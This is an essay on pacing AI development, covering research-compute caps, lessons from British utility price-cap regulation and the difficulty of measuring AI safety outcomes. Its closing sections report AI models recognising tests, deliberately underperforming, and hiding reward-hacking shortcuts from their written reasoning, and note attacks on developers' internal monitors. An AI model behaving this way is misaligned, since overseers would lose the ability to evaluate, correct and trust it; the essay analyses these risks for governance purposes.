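The alternative to capping research compute is to let companies continue until their models become too dangerous. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a highly capable model is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while companies pressed them to approve, so dangerous models could go ahead with official approval. Westover compares waiting for clear danger to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge. A cap on research compute doesn't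 require anyone to know at what point models become too dangerous.

The proposed cap would also cover more than a limit on large training runs, because it includes the compute used for experiments and for AI systems that do research. Lifland (2026) warns in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that if companies had to delay large runs but could keep improving their algorithms, they would build up a store of unused improvements. Progress could then jump once the runs resumed, or someone could steal the improvements in the meantime. Capping research compute would slow the improvements too.

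*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) adds that slower progress could help even without new safety standards, because it gives institutions and cyberdefenders time to adapt. This is the best reason to limit an input deliberately. If the speed of progress is itself dangerous, a rule that slows it can lower the risk even when officials can't measure that risk.

### A model of moving compute to safety

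Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, asks whether a company that does more safety research should take the compute from its customers or its capability researchers. In Gan's model, the company starts with 50 percent of its compute in capability research, 5 percent in safety research and 45 percent serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts, with a 75 percent probability that humans lose control of AI during that time. Gan takes both figures from an example by the AI Futures Project and does not present them as estimates.

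The danger each month depends on how capable the models are and how fast they are improving. Safety research builds a stock of knowledge, S, that reduces it:

monthly danger = danger without safety knowledge × e^(−S)

Adding about 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Adding up the danger over the 18 months gives H, and the probability of catastrophe is:

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed, H is 1.39, which gives 75 percent. Gan then lets a regulator move compute to safety, as long as customers lose no more than 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

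| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Constant increase in safety | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
| Most of the safety work early, in two stages | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Most of the safety work early, in twelve stages | 50% | over a third at first, falling to 5% | the rest | 51% |

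The last rule roughly halves H, to 0.71. Early safety research helps more because the knowledge reduces the danger in every later month. Customers also lose less from it, because the company has less compute and weaker models at that stage.

Capability research keeps half of the compute in every row, so the fall from 75 to 51 percent comes entirely from reducing customers' compute. The AI Futures Project's plan would instead give customers much more. Gan's best-known figure supports a minimum level of safety effort, but it is not an estimate of what a 15 percent cap would achieve.

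The comparison between sources of safety compute is more relevant to the cap. Taking compute from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. If we start from the constant rule in the table, moving a point of compute from research to safety reduces H by 25 percent more than moving a point from customers, but it also delays the final models by 0.11 months, about three days.

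Customers lose more from that delay if the research chips can switch to serving them at the end. If all the chips can switch, taking compute from customers does less harm than slowing research. If none can, slowing research does less harm, and the best constant rule cuts research to 40.7 percent of compute, with a 55 percent probability of catastrophe.

Taking extra safety compute from capability research is also cheaper, whatever happens to the chips, if research starts with more than 64 percent of compute. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73 percent of the company's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers, and therefore concludes that the extra compute should come from research. But the 73 percent includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

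The fall to 51 percent depends on three assumptions. One is that safety research works well. Gan sets its productivity so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If the company learned nothing from it, moving compute from capability research to safety research would raise the risk, because the company would spend longer with dangerous models.

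Another assumption is that the danger ends once the final models are complete. When Gan lets the danger continue, the probability of catastrophe under the constant rule is 99 percent.

The last assumption is that the regulator can see and enforce how the company uses its compute, and that the company has no aims of its own. This leaves out the company's incentive to misreport its research, which makes a quota hard to run. Suppose the company relabels ten percentage points of capability research as safety and changes nothing else. It would report safety rising from 5 to 15 percent, but the risk in Gan's model would still be 75 percent.

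### Gaming the cap

Leicht thinks that limits on inputs are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but that they also look fairly easy to game. Larsen and Dean try to prevent relabelling by counting any work that improves capability as capability research, even if it also improves safety. The project to stop coding agents from cheating would therefore count towards the cap.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary is fuzzy. They would rather count some harmless work as capability research than leave real capability research uncounted, and they would largely ignore activities that use little compute. This makes the cap harder to avoid, but it would also discourage safety work that improves the product, which is the kind companies are otherwise most willing to do. A company at its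 limit could run the anti-cheating project only by giving up other capability research.

Under the plan, companies would log their computing jobs, sort them and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In the full version of their paper, Dean and Larsen (2026) recommend starting with the safety framework that California already requires, so that false figures carry a penalty. They concede that their basic method would not withstand the pressure of a real slowdown, but they think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of a company's total compute, a company that reported using the 15 percent allowed by the cap could be using 21 percent, which is two fifths more.

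Companies have begun to publish some of these figures voluntarily. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give outside evaluators enough access to monitor them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies joined in September 2026, provides for independent auditors but does not specify how much compute should go to safety, as Gan points out.

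Because the cap is a percentage, a company could also do more capability research by using more compute for other things. Under a 15 percent cap, each extra chip-hour of research requires about 5.7 extra chip-hours elsewhere. If a chip costs $2 an hour and the company gives away the extra services, each extra research hour costs it $13.33 in total. If customers cover three quarters of the cost of serving them, the total is only $4.83. The cap would therefore restrain a company with many willing customers much less than one without them. A company might even serve customers at a loss so it could do more research, much as Averch and Johnson expected a utility to enter unprofitable markets.

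The cap is a share of total compute, so the amount of research compute it allows also grows as a company buys chips. Cutting the share from 66 to 15 percent reduces research compute by more than three quarters. But if the company's total compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes, its research compute would return to the original amount in about 13 months, though it would still be far less than without the cap.

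### A shift towards better algorithms

A company with less compute for research could concentrate on ideas that take little compute to test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 pretraining improvements that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used. Researchers could have developed about half of them even if limited to the compute used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, or to eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically, and recommends combining them with other measures.

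These figures understate the compute the research used, because they leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing on large models. The compute behind new ideas was also growing about 2.5-fold a year. The study covers whether researchers could have made a discovery under a cap, but not how long it would have taken them. On the other hand, Barnett expects researchers with less compute to use it more carefully and to look for methods that need less of it, so past experiments may overstate the effect of a cap.

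*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) supports the case for a cap with a model in which better algorithms depend on compute for experiments. In the model, if compute grows half as fast, the length of the tasks that AI can complete also grows half as fast. But the model's central assumption is contestable and rules out an intelligence explosion driven by software alone. The model therefore can't show how well a cap would work if software could improve itself with little extra compute, which is when a delay would matter most.

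Better algorithms would also weaken a cap over time. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at a factor of 3, a company could soon use 15 percent of its compute to do what once took much more, and smaller companies outside the rules could catch up. This objection is weaker if the cap is meant to gain one year than if it is permanent.

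Another objection is that China would overtake American companies while they slowed down. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that having about nine times as much AI compute as China matters more to the United States than a research lead of a few months. Lifland and colleagues add that slower American progress would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to copy. Both replies depend on the United States keeping its lead in chips.

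Some supporters would add a second limit that doesn't depend on sorting research into categories. Under a deployment lag, a company could do its AI research only with models that were at least, say, nine months old. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) judge a compute cap to be about as good as a lag, or slightly better. They would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag has longer-lasting benefits.

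## What happened when utilities were paid for results

Safety-spending quotas and rate-of-return regulation both reward a company for using an input. From the 1980s, many governments instead set utilities' prices years in advance, let them decide how to provide the service, and later added rewards and penalties for service quality. Critics of compute thresholds propose something similar when they ask regulators to judge AI developers by the harm their models do.

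### The price cap

In 1982 the British government was preparing to sell British Telecom (BT), the state telephone monopoly. Officials wanted to limit the company's rate of return. Ministers asked the economist Stephen Littlechild to compare the options, and Littlechild (1983), in *Regulation of British Telecommunications’ Profitability*, recommended a limit on prices instead:

permitted price rise = inflation − X

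Britain then measured inflation by the Retail Prices Index, so people call the rule RPI − X. If inflation is 5 percent and X is 3, the company may raise its prices by 2 percent. In *Incentive Regulation from the Inside*, Littlechild (2024) recalls taking the idea from an abandoned plan for a BT bond, partly because BT could hardly object to a scheme its own advisers had proposed.

Economic analysis had little influence on the value of X. The Treasury wanted 3 to 5, perhaps even 7.5, while BT wanted zero or at most 1. They agreed on 3 after about 15 months, but only by extending the cap to long-distance calls.

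Suppose a company starts with revenue of £1,000 million, which just covers its costs, including a normal return for investors. X is 3, sales stay the same, and the company manages to cut its costs by 5 percent a year. With inflation removed, the five years look like this, in millions of pounds:

| Year | Permitted revenue | Company's costs | Customers save | Company keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 950 | 30 | 20 |
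| 2 | 941 | 903 | 59 | 38 |
| 3 | 913 | 857 | 87 | 56 |
| 4 | 885 | 815 | 115 | 70 |
| 5 | 859 | 774 | 141 | 85 |
| Total | | | 432 | 269 |

Customers get their £432 million even if the company fails to cut its costs, in which case shareholders bear the loss. The company keeps any savings beyond that amount, however it makes them. The regulator reviews the cap at the end of year 5. If it sets the new price at the company's actual costs, customers gain another £85 million a year.

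The reward therefore depends on when the company makes a saving. If it cuts its costs by £50 million a year at the start of year 1, it keeps £250 million before the review, but if it makes the same cut at the start of year 5, it keeps only £50 million. It would do better to delay that cut by a year and keep the saving throughout the next period. British regulators later reduced this problem by letting companies keep some savings for five years, regardless of when they made them.

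A cap also rewards a company for having been wasteful when the cap began. Within days of the report's publication, the MP Tim Eggar objected that the formula assumed BT was already efficient (Hansard, 1983). If £100 million of the costs in the example were waste that any manager could remove, the company would make a large profit with very little skill.

Some costs are outside a company's control, and a price cap that includes them rewards luck. The cap for British Gas, which the government sold in 1986, let the company pass on to customers the price it paid for gas, which made up nearly half of its costs. According to the World Bank's *Has Price Cap Regulation of U.K. Utilities Been a Success?*, that price then fell a lot and customers benefited immediately.

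The incentive works only if the company believes the regulator will let it keep the savings until the review. Littlechild found that belief hard to maintain as Britain's electricity regulator. In 1994 he proposed cutting the prices of local electricity networks immediately by 11 to 17 percent, but newspapers thought the companies were still making too much. He reopened the review the next year and cut prices by a further 10 to 13 percent. Littlechild writes that he was trying to run incentive regulation while the media overwhelmingly demanded rate-of-return regulation.

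### Comparing firms and offering a choice of contracts

A regulator that sets a cap has to guess how far a company's costs can fall, and the company knows more about this than the regulator. Economists proposed two ways to improve the guess.

Andrei Shleifer's *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) describes a rule that bases each company's price on the costs of similar companies, so no company can raise its own price by wasting money. Suppose three water companies spend £380, £400 and £420 per household. The middle company may charge the average of the other two, which is £400. If it cuts its costs to £370, it may still charge £400 and keep the whole £30 saving. The price that each of the other two may charge then falls by £15.

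The company that spends £420 is allowed to charge only £390. It deserves the loss if its managers are careless, but not if it serves a hilly district where pumping water costs more. Shleifer would adjust for such differences statistically. This requires enough companies to estimate the effect of the differences, honest figures from all of them, and no agreement among them to keep costs high.

Littlechild recommended in 1986 that all ten regional water authorities in England and Wales have the same X, so that they would in effect compete. The government decided that their costs and investment needs differed too much for this, so each got its own limit. For the first five years, these limits let prices rise between 3 and 7 percentage points a year faster than inflation. Littlechild now thinks he underestimated how hard it would be to impose one figure on several different companies.

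Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole developed the other idea, a menu of contracts, in work collected in *A Theory of Incentives in Procurement and Regulation* (1993). Suppose a company's costs are either £90 million or £110 million a year, and only the company knows which. In both cases its managers could save £10 million by reorganising, but the effort would cost them the equivalent of £5 million, which doesn't appear in the accounts. If the regulator sets one fixed price, it must offer £105 million to keep a high-cost company in business. A low-cost company would then make a profit of £20 million after counting its managers' effort.

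The regulator could instead let the company choose between a fixed price of £86 million and a contract that repays its recorded costs exactly. A low-cost company takes the fixed price, reorganises and makes £1 million. A high-cost company would lose money on the fixed price, so it takes repayment and has no reason to reorganise. Customers pay £86 million to a low-cost company or £110 million to a high-cost one. If the two types are equally likely, customers pay an average of £98 million instead of £105 million, although the high-cost company wastes £5 million that a fixed price would have saved. A fuller menu would include contracts that repay part of a company's costs.

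Britain's energy regulator, Ofgem, offered electricity networks a menu of this kind from 2005. American regulators have shown little interest. For *The Expansion of Incentive (Performance Based) Regulation of Electricity Distribution and Transmission*, Joskow (2024) reviewed perhaps 100 regulatory reports, orders and similar documents and found that they rarely if ever mentioned menus.

### Lower costs and longer power cuts

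BT's productivity rose much faster than expected when the first cap was set. The regulator raised X from 3 to 4.5 in 1989, then to 6.25 and to 7.5 by 1993. But telephone technology was improving quickly everywhere, and BT had begun to face competitors, so not all of the gain came from the price cap.

The evidence on English and Welsh water is mixed. Frontier Economics, a consultancy working for the industry's trade body, estimated in 2017 that productivity had risen by about 2.1 percent a year since the mid-1990s, after allowing for better quality. David Saal, David Parker and Thomas Weyman-Jones (2007) compared the years before and after privatisation, from 1985 to 2000. They found that technical progress sped up but overall productivity growth did not, because many companies fell further behind the best ones. Productivity might have risen under public ownership too, so the before-and-after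 comparison is more useful for judging the reform.

A utility can cut its costs while its service gets worse. After privatisation, BT stopped publishing figures on its quality of service. By 1987 broken payphones and slow repairs had become a national complaint, though a strike by BT's engineers that year made the problems worse. In a study of British electricity networks from 1991 to 1999, Dimitrios Giannakis, Tooraj Jamasb and Michael Pollitt (2005) found that the companies with the lowest costs did not necessarily provide the most reliable service. But reliability improved across the industry, and this improvement accounted for a significant part of the industry's productivity growth.

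The clearest evidence comes from Anna Ter-Martirosyan and John Kwoka's (2010) study of 78 large American electric utilities from 1993 to 1999, some of them under price caps or similar schemes. Customers of the utilities under these schemes had longer power cuts than other utilities' customers, but not significantly more of them. Where a scheme also included strict quality standards, the standards offset the increase in length.

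The difference between the length and number of outages makes sense. A utility can save money this year by employing fewer repair crews, and customers then wait longer when a line comes down. How often lines come down depends more on the weather and on equipment the utility installed years ago. Seven years of data might therefore not show the full effect of spending less on maintenance.

### Why rewards draw effort away from unmeasured work

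Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained this pattern in *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991). When an employee or company has several tasks that compete for the same time and attention, paying well for one that is easy to measure leaves less for the others. In their best-known example, a teacher whose pay depends on test scores spends less time encouraging curiosity and clear thinking.

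A small version of the model has a company that puts effort *c* into cutting costs and effort *q* into quality. The burden of this effort on the company is:

burden = ½(c² + q² + cq)

The last term makes each task harder when the company does more of the other, because the same engineers do both. Suppose the public gains 12 from each unit of either effort. The regulator can measure costs and choose the reward for cutting them. It can't measure quality, but the company still gains 6 from each unit of quality because its staff take pride in their work and customers complain less. The company chooses the efforts that leave it with the most after subtracting the burden:

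| Reward for cutting costs | Reward for quality | Effort on costs | Effort on quality | Public benefit minus burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 72 |
| 9 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 78 |
| 12 | 6 | 12 | 0 | 72 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 8 | 96 |

Paying the full value of 12 for lower costs eliminates all effort on quality and leaves the public no better off than the weakest reward did. If the regulator can't measure quality, the best reward for cutting costs is 9. If it can measure quality and pays 12 for that too, it can safely pay 12 for lower costs. In electricity, quality standards can serve the same purpose as the payment for quality, which fits what Ter-Martirosyan and Kwoka found.

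Holmström and Milgrom showed that a fixed wage with no bonus can be best when the unmeasured task is important enough. The result depends on work on one task coming at the expense of the other. If replacing an old pipe reduces both leaks and repair bills, a reward for lower costs also improves quality.

### Britain adds targets and combines two budgets

British regulators responded by measuring more kinds of results. From 2002, Ofgem rewarded or penalised local electricity networks based on the number and length of their customers' power cuts, and cuts became rarer and shorter. After a review from 2008 to 2010, it replaced RPI − X with RIIO ("Revenue = Incentives + Innovation + Outputs"), which sets explicit targets for results.

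RIIO also fixed prices for eight years instead of five, so companies could keep their savings for longer. But with a longer period, the regulator's mistakes take longer to correct. The Independent Water Commission's *Final Report* (2025), a government-commissioned review of water in England and Wales, cites a National Audit Office estimate that overly generous allowances cost energy customers £800 million. Ofgem has gone back to five years.

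British regulators also addressed the old bias towards capital, which price caps had never fully removed. At each review they still allowed companies a return on their assets and set separate budgets for investment and running costs. Ofwat, the water regulator, concluded that this led companies to prefer "pouring concrete". In 2014 it combined the two budgets into one allowance for total expenditure, or totex.

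Suppose a company can prevent sewer flooding by building a £10 million storage tank or by spending £8 million to keep the sewers clear. Under the old system, the tank counted as an asset on which the company earned a return, but the cleaning did not. If that return was 2 percentage points above what investors required, the company would earn an extra £200,000 in the first year from building the tank and nothing extra from cleaning the sewers.

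Under totex, the regulator sets in advance the share of spending that is added to the asset base, and that share is the same whatever the company buys. If the share is 60 percent, the £10 million tank adds £6 million and the £8 million cleaning adds £4.8 million. The tank's advantage in the first year shrinks to 2 percent of the £1.2 million difference, or £24,000. If the regulator allows £10 million for the job and lets the company keep half of what it doesn't spend, the company gains £1 million by choosing the cleaning.

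Totex removes most of the reason to prefer one kind of spending over another, but it also makes neglecting whatever the regulator doesn't check easier. The Independent Water Commission heard that companies may have spent maintenance money on new projects, which increase their asset base, or on dividends. Ofwat now takes money back if a company fails to deliver certain promised projects, but this rule covers only about 38 percent of total expenditure, most of it for new or improved assets.

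The water industry's unmeasured task is keeping old pipes in good condition. In 2008 Ofwat had companies revalue all their assets. It expected the estimated cost of wear to fall, but the results implied a large increase. Ofwat did not find the evidence convincing enough to raise allowances across the board, and the industry has never repeated the revaluation. When Scotland looked at the same question, it found that planned investment was meeting only 40 percent of the need.

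### English water companies and their own figures

Ofwat also began to pay for results in 2014. Companies earn more or less depending on how they perform against targets such as leaks, and Ofwat has since added many more targets with larger rewards and penalties. In the first four years after its 2019 review, penalties wiped out the entire permitted return to shareholders at four companies. This gave companies a strong financial interest in the figures used to measure their results, and they collected many of the sewage treatment figures themselves.

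Southern Water, which serves part of the south coast of England, had to sample the water leaving its treatment works. Ofwat (2019) found that employees, including senior managers, had deliberately prevented samples from being taken. They sometimes stopped a works from discharging when a sample was due, so there was nothing to test. The company reported false figures for 2010 to 2017 while some of its works released sewage that it had not fully treated. It discovered the sampling fraud in November 2017, while gathering documents for an Ofwat investigation.

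Ofwat calculated that accurate reports would have cost Southern £91.2 million in performance penalties, including an adjustment for the delay. It ordered the company to pay about £126 million in total, made up of that sum returned to customers, another £31.7 million to them as redress, and a £3 million fine.

That was only £35 million more than honest reporting would have cost. Leaving aside damage to its reputation and the £90 million criminal fine it received in 2021 for illegal sewage discharges, Southern would have expected to save money by misreporting unless it thought the chance of being caught was above 72 percent. Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Lessons from Southern Water* reports that Ofwat had warned the company in 2008 about manipulating and hiding information. A fine can make up for a low chance of detection, but it has to be several times the gain. If regulators catch one case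 in five, the fine must be at least four times the penalties avoided, on top of repayment of those penalties.

Water companies have improved in some respects. Between 1995 and 2020, they cut the ammonia their treatment works released into rivers by about 80 percent and the phosphorus by 68 percent. The share of English bathing waters that met the minimum standard rose from 46 percent in 1995 to 91.8 percent in 2024. The Independent Water Commission credits much of this to environmental law, which set firm limits, so these gains don't show that financial rewards work.

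The Commission concluded that Ofwat had relied too heavily on statistical comparisons between companies and knew too little about each one. Some companies argued that the comparisons kept weak performers weak, because a company that missed its targets lost the money it needed to improve. The Commission wants the regulator to give roughly equal weight to the statistics and to the judgement of supervisors who know the company well.

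The government accepted much of this and went further on measurement. It will abolish Ofwat and create a single water regulator, according to Mondaq's *Independent Water Commission final report*. In a ministerial statement of January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), it promised to end companies' self-monitoring and to publish data in near real time. The EFRA Committee's *Reforming the water sector* (2026), a report by MPs, adds that the regulator must verify the data companies supply and track small pollution incidents that add up. The committee's *Water sector reform must close loopholes on pollution reporting* (2026) also warns that supervisors who work closely with companies may come to take their side. The Liberal Democrats' *DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill* complains that the government had still not introduced the necessary bill by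 2 December.

### When paying for results works

Paying for results has worked best when the outcome is frequent and easy to observe, the regulator can compare similar companies, somebody other than the company measures the result, and failures are small enough to learn from. Power cuts meet these conditions fairly well, sewage treatment less so, and catastrophic harm from AI hardly at all:

| Condition | Power cuts | Sewage treatment in England | Catastrophic harm from AI |
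|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent, observable outcomes | Yes | Frequent, but often hidden | No |
| Comparable companies | Mostly, after allowing for weather and terrain | Partly; companies dispute the comparisons | Only a few, with different models and customers |
| Independent measurement | Partly; customers notice at once | Weak; companies took their own samples | Weak; developers hold most of the evidence |
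| Failures small enough to learn from | Usually | Usually | No |

AI developers do have some frequent, smaller failures, such as the break-ins during tests in 2026. A regulator could reward developers for having fewer of these if it could be sure of hearing about them. The Hugging Face hack showed that it currently can't, and a financial penalty for each reported break-in would give companies a reason to stay silent, just as Southern Water's managers had a reason to avoid taking samples.

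AI developers are also harder to compare than water companies. Ten water companies do much the same job every year, with pipes and pumps that engineers understand. The handful of AI developers release models that differ in ability and in who may use them, and they replace those models within months. If one developer has twice as many incidents as another, it may be careless, or it may have more customers or look harder for problems.

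Catastrophes are the greatest obstacle to paying AI developers for results. An electricity regulator that sets the wrong penalty sees longer power cuts and corrects it at the next review. But if a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of contributing to a catastrophe, its developer would probably have a perfect record for decades, and so would a developer that had reduced the chance to 1 in 100,000. Both would earn the same reward for having no catastrophes. Strong rewards for avoiding smaller incidents could even increase the risk of catastrophe, if they led developers to move staff away from preventing one.

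Utility regulators never relied on results alone, even with better data. Joskow found that no American state uses a simple price cap by itself for electricity distribution. States combine incentives with reviews of companies' actual spending, usually every three to five years, and he regards the two as complements.

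## What a usable measure of AI safety outcomes would require

British regulators could already count power cuts when they began paying companies to prevent them, but nobody has a comparable measure of AI safety. Such a measure should pass five tests before legislators attach duties or penalties to it.

A usable measure should track harm, so that a better score means less danger. It should be repeatable, because a developer can't plan around a rule if two competent teams examine the same model and reach different results. Faking a good result should be harder than earning one. The result should arrive while someone can still act on it, preferably before release. The people who take the measurement should have no stake in the result, unlike the Southern Water staff who sampled the company's sewage.

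Training compute is fairly repeatable and available early, but it tracks harm poorly. The alternatives track harm better and do worse on most of the other tests:

| Measure | Tracks harm | Repeatable | Costly to fake | In time | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | Partly | Fairly, with equal tools and effort | No | Yes | Sometimes |
| Trials of how much a model helps novices | Better | Hard to repeat; small samples | Fairly | Often late | Sometimes |
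| Incident and near-miss rates | Well for frequent harms, poorly for catastrophes | Only if everyone searches equally hard | No | After the event | Rarely |
| Tests of safeguards | Partly | Depends on the attackers' skill | Fairly, since outsiders can try again | Yes | Often |
| Overall risk estimates | Directly, in principle | No | No | Yes | Reviewers rely on company evidence |

### How the candidates measure up

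Dangerous-capability tests are quick, but they show what a model can do more reliably than what it can't. In June METR (2026) ran 38 of its hardest software tasks on Claude Mythos 5 and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, because doing so would have required more hard tasks. A law that exempts less capable models requires such a limit.

Trials with novices come closer to the harm that legislators fear. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 people attempted laboratory work related to making a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent in the other group, a difference of one person. The results appeared about half a year after the trial, by which time developers had released better models.

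Small samples are a serious problem when success is rare. In the earlier example of a capability-based trigger, the duty began when a model raised an attacker's chance of success from 1 to 1.5 percent. Researchers would need about 7,700 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that rise at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need only about 40 people per group for an easier task on which success might rise from 20 to 50 percent, but they would then have to assume that a model's help with the easier task carries over to the harder one.

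Safeguard tests measure how hard it is to get prohibited help from a model. Testers might report that experts needed 40 hours to get past its refusals, but a better team might need four, and an attacker using a published method may need only minutes. A rule would therefore have to specify who attacks, for how long, and how often they repeat the test. The same kind of test works on a company's internal defences. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its own models and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

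An overall risk estimate combines all this evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its assessment of misalignment, meaning AI that acts against its developers' intentions, on eight claims. Several use phrases such as "very unlikely" and "somewhat unlikely", which different readers may take to mean different probabilities. If a catastrophe requires three independent events, each described as "unlikely", a reader who takes the word to mean 20 percent will put the risk at 1 in 125, while one who takes it to mean 5 percent will put it at 1 in 8,000.

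### What a clean record can prove

Suppose a model gives dangerous help with probability *p* each time someone asks for it in a certain way. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound on *p* is the value at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When *p* is small, the left side is close to e^(−np). So np is about −ln 0.05, which is almost exactly 3, and:

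upper bound ≈ 3/n

James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand explained this "rule of three" to doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). A surgeon who has done 30 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above about 10 percent.

To show that a model fails less than once in 100,000 attempts, testers need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If they see one failure, they need about 474,000 trials in total, and if they see two, about 630,000. Automated tests are affordable at this scale, since 300,000 trials at 10 cents each cost $30,000. If each trial took an expert an hour, 300,000 trials would take about 150 years of full-time work.

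Whether a rate of 1 in 100,000 is good enough depends on how often people ask for dangerous help. If they asked 10 million times a year, the model would still give it about 100 times.

Other industries face the same problem. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated in *Driving to Safety* (2016) that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 percent confidence, that they were as safe as American drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years. Showing with the same confidence that an aircraft meets the American limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours would take 3 billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years for one aircraft flying continuously. Aviation regulators therefore rely heavily on design rules and on analysing how parts could fail.

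### Why the formula fails for unprecedented events

The rule of three assumes that the trials are independent and resemble the situations that matter. AI tests often break the first assumption. Suppose testers write 300 scenarios, run each one 1,000 times and see no failures. If the scenario alone determines whether the model fails, they have 300,000 results but only 300 independent trials. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 percent, not the 0.001 percent that 300,000 independent trials would give.

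The second assumption fails when someone is trying to cause harm. Testers sample requests they have thought of, while an attacker looks for a request that works and then repeats it. A failure that occurs in one of a million random trials could occur every time for the attacker.

The risk of an unprecedented catastrophe is even harder to measure, because nobody can run trials of one. Testers can only try stand-ins, such as a simulated attack on a power company. The real event might involve a more capable model or circumstances that no tester imagined, and even a million simulations in which nothing went wrong would provide little evidence about the risk in either case.

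Nuclear engineers estimate the risk of a rare accident by breaking it into steps and estimating the probability of each. Suppose a model could cause a disaster only by getting past three safeguards. About 150 trials of each safeguard without a failure would indicate that its failure rate is below 2 percent. If the safeguards failed independently, the chance of all three failing together would then be below 1 in 125,000. Testers could show this with about 450 trials, instead of the 375,000 they would need if they tested the three safeguards together.

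But safeguards often fail together because they share a weakness. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut off power from the grid, and the tsunami it caused disabled 12 of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators. If three AI monitors are built on similar models, a trick that fools one may fool the others. If a trick fools all three in 1 case in 1,000, the chance of disaster is at least 1 in 1,000, however good each monitor's separate test results look. A regulator can reasonably use trials with no failures to check that a model refuses a known kind of request, but not to certify that it will never contribute to a catastrophe.

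### Volkswagen's emissions tests

Even a repeatable measure can fail if the company knows the conditions of the test. American regulators measured cars' exhaust in a laboratory, running the cars on rollers at a published pattern of speeds. From 2008 Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

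The laboratory emissions test gave consistent results before the cars went on sale, but Volkswagen could cheat on it with only some code, whereas making the cars cleaner on the road would have cost money and reduced performance. Researchers at West Virginia University found the difference between laboratory and road emissions by driving diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments. One Volkswagen exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35 and another by 5 to 20. The non-profit group that commissioned the work had expected it to show that American diesels were clean.

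Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It confessed in September 2015, after officials refused to approve its 2016 diesels until it explained the results. The scandal has cost the company more than €30 billion.

Europe added road tests in 2017. Because traffic and weather vary, the rules at first let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit on the road. Regulators gave up some precision for a measure that was harder to fake. An AI regulator could similarly send test requests through ordinary customer accounts, at times the developer can't predict, and compare the results with the developer's own tests. This would work for released models, but not for the unreleased ones that caused several of the 2026 incidents.

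### Models that behave differently in tests

Unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to behave differently in tests, an AI model can learn to do so without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever the grader sees. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. METR's main disagreement was that the model's ability to recognise tests might have weakened the evidence. Anthropic's August risk report lists two related limits: models may recognise tests more often than the company believes, and they may have stronger hidden abilities. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the safety report on a model released in October, also has a section on test recognition and deliberate underperformance in its assessment of biological and other weapons risks.

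Test recognition also weakens the statistical evidence. If a model recognises 90 percent of tests and always behaves well in those, 300,000 trials without a failure provide about as much evidence as 30,000 unrecognised ones. Testers can't measure that percentage reliably, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

Developers look for such recognition mainly in a model's written reasoning, the text it produces while working through a problem, but this evidence can easily become unreliable. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high score without doing the task properly. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2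 to 36.4 percent.

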